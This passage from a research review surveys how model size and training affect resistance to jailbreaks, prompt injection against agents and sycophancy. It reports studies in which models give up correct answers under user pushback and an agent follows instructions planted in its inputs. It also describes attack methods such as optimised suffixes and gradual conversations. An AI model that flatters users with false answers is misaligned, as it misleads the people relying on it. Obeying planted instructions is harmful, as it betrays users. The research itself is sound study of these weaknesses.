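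The label "inverse" is debatable even for the standard prompt, since the largest model did better than the next largest. Wei and colleagues call a similar curve on another of the tasks U-shaped. But the recovery was small, and the smallest model still did best by a wide margin.

Wei and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the U-shape occurs because each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In the injection task, the distractor is to obey the latest instruction. Medium-sized models are capable enough to follow the distractor but not to ignore it and do the real task, as the largest models can. If they are right, increasing scale first creates this weakness and eventually removes it.

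However, the solved example suggests that the main obstacle was the model's disposition rather than its ability. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.5, while adding one solved example to the largest model's prompt lowered it by 1.3. The model could evidently do the task much better than it did with the standard prompt, and needed only a demonstration of what to do with an embedded order. Sycophancy, covered in the next section, may also get worse with size.

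### Small chat models and attacks they can't follow

Most of the models in the contest had only been pretrained. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested chat models, which had whatever safety training their developers had given them. They chose 59 models that people might put on a phone, from 15 families and with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 kinds of jailbreak.

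Wang and colleagues compared model size with ASR using Spearman's correlation (ρ), which measures how well two rankings agree. A positive value means that larger models were easier to attack. The correlation averaged +0.11 across all the attacks, which is not statistically significant. But it was +0.44 and +0.50 for two attacks built around long, readable prompts, and both values were significant. One of these attacks evolves new versions of jailbreaks that people have written, and the other combines an elaborate template with an optimised suffix.

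The full results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models show how much the kind of attack matters within one model family. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of questions that got a harmful answer. It is not strictly a rate per attempt, because some attacks query the model many times while building a prompt.

| Qwen3 model | Asked outright | Evolved jailbreaks | Template and suffix | Gradual conversation | Average of all 12 |
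|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 40.6% |

Qwen3 appears safer with size when asked the questions outright but less safe when the template is used, and the average hardly changes. The evolved jailbreaks don't fit the overall trend, because they rarely worked on the largest model. With only 70 questions, differences of about ten points could be chance, but the rise from 41.4% to 95.7% is far too large for that.

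More training data and greater general ability, which Wang and colleagues measured with the knowledge test MMLU, helped only against the cruder attacks. A negative number in this table means that models with more data or higher MMLU scores were harder to attack.

| Correlation with ASR | Asked outright | Optimised nonsense | Template and suffix | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | −0.49 | −0.52 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
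| MMLU score | −0.71 | −0.60 | +0.55 | +0.54 |

The likely reason is that a complicated attack works only if the model can follow it. In a gradual conversation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and slowly moves towards the harmful one. This worked on the two MobiLlama models only 1.4% and 8.6% of the time, yet the same models answered 52.9% and 64.3% of the harmful questions when asked directly. They were plainly unsafe, but they couldn't follow the gradual conversation well enough for the attack to work.

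Wang and colleagues had another model rate how relevant each response was to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best also gave the least relevant responses to them. Three long attacks succeeded 12 to 16 percentage points more often against the version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini that could read much longer texts than against the other version.

These correlations come from models that differ in many ways besides size, but some comparisons within a model family show how much training can matter. One version of MiniCPM-2B was trained on example answers, and another was then also trained on preferences between answers. The extra training raised ASR from 18.6% to 45.7% for questions asked directly, and from 41.7% to 60.5% on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that preference data focused on helpfulness can make a model less likely to refuse.

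In a smaller comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tried 250 prompts on each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Here, by contrast, larger models tended to be harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.64 (p = 0.12). The result is inconclusive because, with only seven models, the correlation would have to be beyond about −0.75 to be statistically significant.

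The measurements are also shaky. Niloy and Rahaman used Phi-4, the largest of the seven models, as the main judge of whether answers were harmful, and they had not yet checked its judgments against human ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ASR of the seven models (40.8%) under a simpler judge that matched stock refusal phrases, but the second lowest (18.4%) under Phi-4. Even so, ASR under Phi-4 was 62.0% for Mistral-7B and 29.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, which are the same size, so something other than the number of parameters must account for the difference.

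### Agents too weak to be attacked

An agent can also look resistant just because it is bad at tasks in general. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested Qwen3 models as agents in AgentDojo, a simulation of office work such as banking, messaging and travel booking. Another language model wrote instructions and planted them in the material the agent would read. Zhu and Yang measured the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt and progress, which is how far the agent got, on average, through the attacker's list of steps.

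| Qwen3 agent | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR | Progress towards attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 30.8% | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| 14B | 27.7% | 18.7% | 28.8% |

The smallest model's attack success rate (ASR) was low enough to make it look like one of the most secure agents ever tested, but it also failed nine out of ten ordinary tasks when nobody was interfering. Zhu and Yang conclude that its low ASR partly reflects this weakness, and warn against treating the low rate as evidence of safety.

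Low capability can reduce ASR more than it reduces ordinary task success. The 0.6B agent completed about a third as many tasks as the 4B agent, so its ASR would have been about 14% if it had fallen by the same proportion. But an attacker's goal often takes several steps, and each step adds a chance of failure, as each digit does in arithmetic tests that give credit only for a fully correct answer. The 0.6B agent's progress score shows that it seldom took even the first step. It may not have understood the planted instruction, or may never have opened the message that contained it.

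Neither rate keeps rising with size. Task completion peaked at 32.1% for the 8B agent, which also got furthest along the attacker's steps, and both measures dropped for the 14B agent. This drop is more interesting than the smallest model's low score because lack of ability doesn't obviously explain it. The 14B agent was nearly as good at ordinary work as the 4B agent but fell for fewer than half as many attacks. It may have been more resistant. But Zhu and Yang developed their attacks against the 4B agent and apparently changed only the target for this comparison, so the attacks may have suited mid-sized models best.

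The completion rates also call for some caution, because what seems to be the same 4B agent completes 54.0% of its ordinary tasks elsewhere in the paper, compared with 30.8% here.

### Why capacity might matter in theory

There are also mathematical arguments that larger networks should be more robust. The best known is the universal law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It applies to networks that fit their training data very closely, including the random errors in it.

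Suppose there are n training examples, each described by d numbers. A network needs roughly n parameters to memorise them. Bubeck and Sellke showed that it needs many more, roughly n × d, to memorise them smoothly. A smooth network is one whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. For a network with p parameters, the steepest change in output per unit of change in input is at least about

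√(nd / p)

If a network has memorised noisy data in which each example consists of 100 numbers, and it has as many parameters as training examples, its steepness (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) is at least about 10. With 100 times as many parameters, the minimum falls to about 1. The smaller network must therefore have places where a tiny change to the input changes the output a lot, which is what an attacker looks for. The relationship holds for a wide range of data and network types.

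Under the law, size is necessary for smoothness. A large network can be smooth, but the law doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will make it so. The law also doesn't fit language models well. The largest Pythia model had about 25 training tokens for every parameter, so it could not have memorised its data in the sense the law requires. Manipulation also usually involves more than a tiny change to the input. A planted instruction changes what the text means, and a perfectly smooth model could still obey it.

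Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a theory closer to language models. It deals with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. An adversary shifts the kind of task the model meets, and the theory limits how much its error can grow in the worst case:

extra error ≤ C · ρ · √(d/m) + ρ² / (2√N) + a small remainder

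Here ρ is the strength of the shift, d the number of quantities that define the task, N the number of examples in the prompt and C a constant. The variable m, the width of each attention head, represents the size of the model. Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different places in the text.

When the first term is larger, a model with heads four times as wide can tolerate a shift twice as strong for the same extra error, which is the basis for the paper's title. However, the second term doesn't depend on m. If the acceptable extra error is ε, even infinitely wide heads are guaranteed safe only up to a shift of about √(2ε√N), ignoring the remainder. Beyond that, a larger model doesn't improve the guarantee unless the prompt also contains more examples.

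Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the key derivations, so the main uncertainty is how well the assumptions match actual models. The theory describes a single-layer network with simplified, linear attention. The network fits straight-line relationships to data with normally distributed noise, and training is assumed to find the best possible parameters. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a model's sensitivity falls in proportion to √(d/m) as its heads get wider. Much of the conclusion depends on this assumption, because the formula they derive for the trained model's sensitivity does not contain m. The result is an upper limit on the damage, so the guarantee is stronger for larger models, but it does not prove that smaller ones will fail.

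Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to sort texts into two groups, such as safe and unsafe, after reading a few labelled examples. The researchers flipped some of the labels and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which the model was still more than 70% accurate. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated a slightly larger share than the 7-billion model (0.60 versus 0.57), which the researchers attributed to the smaller model having more layers.

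A model that is less than 70% accurate with correct labels automatically gets a robustness score near zero. This happened to every BLOOM and OPT model and to the small Pythia models. The 0.90 correlation between accuracy without an attack and robustness is therefore partly a result of how robustness was defined. The scoring that Howe and colleagues used avoids this problem.

A high score may not reflect learning from the examples either. When half the labels are wrong, the examples carry no information about which label is right, so a model that is still more than 70% accurate must be relying on what it had already learned about safe and unsafe text. McKenzie and colleagues found the same tendency in larger models and treated it as a flaw. On one of their tasks, which redefines a familiar symbol and asks a question about it, PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1 billion parameters to 44.1%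 at 540 billion. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pretraining, which helps when the prompt is wrong but causes errors when it is right. Flipped labels also leave out most of what makes an injection or a jailbreak work, because they contain no order to obey or request to refuse.

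## Sycophancy: size, preference training and pressure from users

A user can trigger sycophancy just by expressing an opinion or doubting the model's answer, which takes less effort than a jailbreak or an injection. Sycophancy is also a good test of whether resistance is a capability or a disposition, because researchers can first check that the model answers a question correctly. If it then changes its answer when the user disagrees, a lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

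### Agreeing with opinions and giving up facts

One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's view. The best-known questions of this kind come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022). In one, a user named Alice says she is a natural language processing researcher who thinks her field is doing well, then asks whether most of its recent work is on the wrong track. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's view. When there are two options, random guessing would give about 50%.

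The other kind of test challenges a model after it has answered correctly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual and mathematical questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and later asked for a final answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They counted apologies and changed answers separately, since a model can apologise and still keep its answer.

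Accuracy fell by up to 27% even when users said they thought a wrong answer was right but were "really not sure". Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked.

The two kinds of test measure different things. Political questions have no correct answer, so a model with no settled view can agree with the user without contradicting itself, but a model that abandons a correct answer gives the user false information. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) connected the two by using the opinion format for 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Google's Flan-PaLM models, apart from the smallest, rejected nearly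 all of the sums when the user gave no view, but tended to agree when a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum.

### The early evidence on size

Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on opinion questions, and agreement with the user rose sharply with size. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and even models with only pretraining were sycophantic. Perez and colleagues thought this might come from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

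Wei and colleagues found the same trend in Google's pretrained PaLM models, on questions about language research, philosophy and politics. Agreement rose by 19.8% (apparently percentage points) from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, increased agreement further at every size. It raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, more than the 19.8% rise from making the model nearly eight times larger.

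Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. Some users say only that they are liberal, and the model has to infer what a liberal would think of a particular policy. If so, part of the trend arises because larger models identify the user's view more accurately, rather than because they defer to it more. The examples used in instruction tuning may not have taught models to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

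The blogger nostalgebraist disputed the trend in a 2023 post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's pretrained models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time (53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002), and larger models agreed no more often than smaller ones. A commenter with access to the pretrained version of GPT-4 reported 56.7% over 1,000 questions, which is too far from 50% to be chance but a small effect for a much more capable model. Among OpenAI's models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were sycophantic, while the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

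The discussion under the post ruled out some simple explanations for the disagreement. Perez asked whether the post had averaged the probability of the agreeable answer instead of counting how often that answer was the more likely one, as the original paper did. Counting gave nearly the same result, and so did wording closer to the original prompt. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. According to the comments on the post's other version, *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, Perez had said they had not.

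The post is good evidence that size alone does not make a pretrained model sycophantic, but it covers only one of the question sets and doesn't explain the trend in PaLM. Differences in pretraining data could account for all three results. Larger models predict their training text better, so they should be more agreeable if that text contains many conversations between like-minded people, but not necessarily otherwise. Nobody in this exchange tested this by changing the data.

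### How preference training rewards agreement

Developers train most assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a preference model to predict which answer people will choose. They then train the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, the assistant should learn to tell them so.

To see what such data rewards, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then predicted people's choices with the formula

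P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. α is the weight of that feature, and σ is the logistic function. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. The effects were small, since a single feature could raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56% at most.

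A small bias can still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest score instead of reproducing the raters' percentages. If two answers are otherwise equal and the agreeable one scores slightly higher, a fully optimised model would always give the agreeable one. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the preference model behind Claude 2, however, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Choosing the best of many candidate answers with that preference model still gave less truthful results than choosing with a version instructed to favour truthful ones.

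Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later tested whether people favour agreement when it is wrong, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded answers in three preference datasets by how far they validated the user, and judged whether each user's claim was valid. The figures below show, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

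| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, is also the one Sharma and colleagues used. Its raters preferred agreeable answers, but more strongly when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, shows the opposite pattern. Its voters strongly preferred validation on claims that a good adviser would dispute. Preference data therefore doesn't always favour flattery, and the source of the ratings matters. Even from examples where the user was right, a model could wrongly learn that agreement itself earns the reward.

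In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that users complained and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, relays OpenAI's explanation that it had trained too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it.

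This pressure can come from model judges as well as human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with another model as the judge. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Context can have a larger effect than this, even without training. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

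### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Preference data that contains almost no sycophancy can still make a model sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through each stage of its post-training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and replied to each answer with 11 kinds of pushback. After learning from example answers, the model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

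DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers found nothing in OLMo's pairs that obviously taught it to give in. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

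The explanation lies in which models wrote the answers. For nearly half of the 260,000 pairs, OLMo's developers had taken the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. They wanted OLMo to learn from the difference in quality, but the larger Qwen was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to pushback. If one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is

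reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write answer y. The reward is high for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. This includes giving in to a user, even though the training pairs hardly ever show it.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The clearest evidence comes from swapping which teacher's answers were labelled as chosen. The student gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were chosen, but only 0.6% of the time when Qwen3-0.6B's were.

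Both students had 7 billion parameters, learned from the same questions and answers, and could answer the test questions correctly. The almost sixtyfold difference in the rate therefore came from training alone. Every objection in the test was mistaken, so the test can't show whether the firmer student could tell valid objections from mistaken ones or just ignored them all.

The effect grew with the amount of data, following much the same curve as the student's learning of the preferences. It took at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to match the official model's 32%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, based on the model's internal activity, did not reduce sycophancy. The cause seems to be a slight tendency spread across the whole dataset, which a developer would struggle to find by reading examples.

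Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In Tülu-3-8B, whose developers drew answers from a pool of many models, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. When they trained OLMo to imitate the chosen answers without contrasting them with rejected ones, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

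These results also show how size can matter indirectly. Developers like to take chosen answers from large models because the answers are better, but large models also often give in more to users. A small model trained on those answers can therefore become more sycophantic because of its teacher's size.

### Training models to hold their ground

Training can also reduce sycophancy, as Wei and colleagues showed with simple artificial examples. They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a user's opinion that agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way. Because the opinion did not help predict the answer, training favoured ignoring it.

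The method works only for claims whose truth the model already knows. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user states a view. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model without the user's opinion and removed the claims it got wrong. The extra training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the 8-billion-parameter model and six hours on 512 chips for the 540-billion-parameter one.

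On opinion questions, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model, with no regular trend by size. In the 8-billion-parameter model it fell by 8.8%, which reversed about a third of the increase from instruction tuning. Size mattered much more on the false sums. The larger models usually followed the user before the training and rejected nearly every false sum after it, although the training contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with every false sum.

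Wei and colleagues suspect that the smallest model passed the filter partly by guessing, so its training set still contained many claims it didn't understand. The 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically when they trained it without the filter, which supports this explanation. The same kind of training produced resistance in the larger models but failed in the smallest, apparently because the smallest lacked the knowledge that the training depends on. This is some of the best evidence for the interaction hypothesis. But the test contained only false sums, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have scored perfectly. The researchers tried adding true sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them as true even when the user gave no opinion.

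Consistency training, a later approach, needs no labelled answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take a model's own answer to a plain question and train the model to respond the same way when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the model learns to keep its original answer, it can only be as accurate as it was without the cue.

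### Conflicting results on size in 2026

Studies from 2026 variously report that sycophancy falls with model size, rises with it, or falls and rises at different sizes. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports the strongest correlation, in six models that process both images and text. Each model rated how well 173,810 pictures of fantasy characters matched their written descriptions, and explained its ratings. The study counted a rating as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the explanation mentioned less than 30% of the description's details, weighted by how distinctive they were. The sycophancy rate fell from 22.3% for a model with 450 million parameters to 6.0% for one with 7 billion, and its correlation with the logarithm of size was −0.96.

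This is weak evidence about pressure from users, because no user stated a view. It measures unsupported praise, which could come from poor visual perception or careless explanations as easily as from a tendency to please users. The correlation also depends heavily on the smallest model. Among the other five it is about −0.71, which is not significant with so few models. The two models with 7 billion parameters scored differently, at 10.5% and 6.0%. All six models came from different developers, so their training differed as well as their size.

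In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models how confident scientists are in 770 claims from US climate reports, with four options from "very high" to "low". In one version, the user named a level far from the correct one and said several researchers had told them it was right. The table shows the share of correct answers under this pressure when the models were given only the claim.

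| Gemma-3 model | Correct | Qwen2.5 model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 54.2% | 0.5B | 0.0% |
| 1B | 0.0% | 7B | 7.4% |
| 4B | 0.0% | 32B | 36% |
| 12B | 26.9% | | |

The tiny Gemma model appears the most robust, probably because it ignored both the user and the claim. It scored 54.2% both with and without pressure, and "high" was the correct answer for 53.9% of the claims, so a model that nearly always chose "high" would score almost the same. The next two sizes could understand what the user said and followed it every time. Larger models partly recovered. This pattern resembles the U-shape in PaLM's results on some inverse-scaling tasks.

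Giving the models the evidence did not always help. Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 26.9% to 11.7% when the prompt also included a summary of the evidence and the remaining research gaps, perhaps because the gaps made the user's doubts seem reasonable. It rose to 47.3% once the text explained how confident the experts were and why. Qwen2.5-32B reached 66.5% with the same full explanation. Even with that explanation, when the models mostly just had to repeat an answer given in the text, many still got it wrong because a user disagreed.

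On questions of judgement, the effect of size is also unclear. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open models the same personal dilemmas and doubtful statements in eight versions, including ones where the user sounded confident, upset or eager for reassurance. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its verdict least on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely. A model that always sides with the user also never changes its verdict, so a steady verdict isn't necessarily a good one.

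### Giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones

Changing an answer after pushback is sometimes the right thing to do. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, therefore counted both kinds of change. Five models judged whether arguments about cause and effect were sound, and then a user told them to think again, whether or not they had been right. If a is the share of correct first answers, b the share of those that the model abandons and g the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

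final accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)g

| Model | Correct at first (a) | Final accuracy | Right answers abandoned (b) | Wrong answers corrected (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

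GPT-3.5 was the least accurate model at first and the most accurate after the challenge, because it had many errors to correct and kept most of its right answers. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered almost every question correctly at first but abandoned many of those answers when challenged. The two Claude models differed by 15 points in initial accuracy but abandoned right answers at nearly the same rate, which suggests that their shared training mattered more than their ability. The sample is too small to establish this and includes models from only two companies.

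### Why the difficulty of the task matters

The stronger of two models gave in to users more often in a test on hard mathematics. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) used the 100 problems with the longest solutions from a set of school-level word problems. A user claimed to have calculated the answer and gave a wrong number. GPT-5.1 solved 76 of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved only 43, but GPT-5.1 answered with the user's number 8 times and GPT-3.5 never did. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

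The order reversed on easier problems. The best comparison comes from runs in which a second model checked each answer and could send it back for correction. Chang also tried a single prompt telling the model to trust its own verified result over the user's hint, but the paper gives no result for GPT-3.5 with that prompt on the easier set.

| Share of answers that adopted the user's wrong number | 100 hard problems | 500 easier problems |
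|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers checked | 0% | 24–32% |
| GPT-5.1, answers checked | 3–4% | 0.2–0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 0% | not given |
| GPT-5.1, single prompt | 8.0% | 11.4% |

Chang's explanation is that a model can accept a wrong number only if it can construct a plausible route to it, which GPT-3.5 could do only for simple problems. Sycophancy would therefore appear to rise with capability in a study that used only hard problems, but could appear to fall in one that used only easier problems. This would explain some of the disagreement between studies.

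The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. A model can copy a number without justifying it, and GPT-3.5 adopted the user's number 68% of the time when it had to answer the easier problems without reasoning. In the paper's main example of sycophancy in GPT-5.1, the model works out that the answer is 15, notes that the user's 7 is wrong, and then answers 7. It fails to act on correct reasoning rather than producing a clever rationalisation. The exact rates are also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists GPT-3.5's rate on the easier problems with checking as 0%.

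Difficulty can't explain every result either. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all of their models could answer, yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave in far more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. They usually pushed back by saying only that the answer was wrong. A very small model may repeat its answer because it makes little use of such an objection, as the smallest Gemma model seems to have done. Copying a number that the user supplies is easier. When they also suggested a wrong answer, every model gave in more, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

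## What adversarial training adds, and how size changes it

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with examples prepared in advance. In adversarial training, the developer produces the examples by attacking the model as it learns, so the attacks change as the model improves. Howe and colleagues call this an industry-standard way to make models more robust. It is also a good test of the interaction hypothesis, because researchers can give models of different sizes the same training and compare the results.

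### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's loss low on average. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst available attack. Madry and colleagues gave the standard formula in 2017, for image classifiers:

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(θ, x + a, y) ] }

Here x is an input, y is the correct response, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss. A is the set of attacks the developer wants to defend against, and x + a is the input with attack a applied. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the attack that maximizes the loss. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the parameters to minimize that loss.

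Suppose training could end with one of two sets of parameters, and there are three possible attacks. The first set has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 under these attacks, and the second has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first has the lower average loss (0.37 against 0.50), but an attacker would use the third attack every time. Adversarial training therefore selects the second set, whose worst loss is 0.6.

With text, nobody can find the true maximum. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different suffixes of ten tokens, so researchers settle for the best attack that a limited search can find. Howe and colleagues used this loop:

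1. Train the model on its ordinary task, and start an empty pool of attacked texts.
2. Attack the current model on a random selection of training texts, and add 200 attacked texts to the pool with their correct labels.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary, unattacked texts.
4. Train the model on these examples, save a copy and go back to step 2.

Each round's attacks target the latest version of the model, so the model can't succeed by memorising answers to the first batch. The ordinary texts keep it good at its original job, and its accuracy on them usually stayed the same or improved. The method's weakness is that the model gets no practice in resisting kinds of attack that the search never finds.

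### Larger models need fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues ran this loop on Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 7 billion. The main attack was again the optimised ten-token suffix. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to below 20%, while adding only 1,000 attacked texts to the pool in total. Further rounds brought the ASR below 5% for models of every size, and the resistance held against a stronger version of the same attack.

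Adversarial training made even the smallest Pythia model resistant, though it has less than a thousandth of the largest one's parameters. This suggests that resistance is not purely a capability of large models. However, the tasks were simple, and even this model performed well on most of them before any attack.

In the experiments, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given attack success rate, but they consistently used more compute overall because each round required more. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model ten times as large that needs half as many examples still uses five times as much compute.

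Where large models started out more resistant than small ones, they stayed ahead during training but did not widen the gap. Some of them may have needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, mainly because they had less to improve.

Size mattered more in some of the tests that changed the attack after training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
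| Optimised suffix | Weaker suffix attack that builds up its text token by token | None, since resistance carried over at every size |
| Random tokens | Optimised suffix | Small models gained more |
| Optimised suffix | Same attack, placed 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Optimised suffix | Same attack, placed at the start of the text | None, since no size resisted reliably |

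Surprisingly, training only on random tokens cut the stronger attack's ASR on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to lower an ASR near 100%, where small models start, while larger models, which start lower, need more sophisticated ones.

The third row of the table is the study's best evidence for the interaction hypothesis. All the models had the same kind of training, and it generalized better in the larger ones to an attack that was not in the training data. But the new attack was only the old one moved slightly earlier in the text. Moving it all the way to the start defeated every model, although the researchers had the resources to run that test only once per size. Switching from nonsense tokens to a persuasive argument would change the attack far more than moving a string does.

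### Can attackers keep up?

To see who gains when both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% ASR on the spam task, after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size roughly follow a straight line. If its slope is s, then

attack compute needed = c · (defence compute)^s

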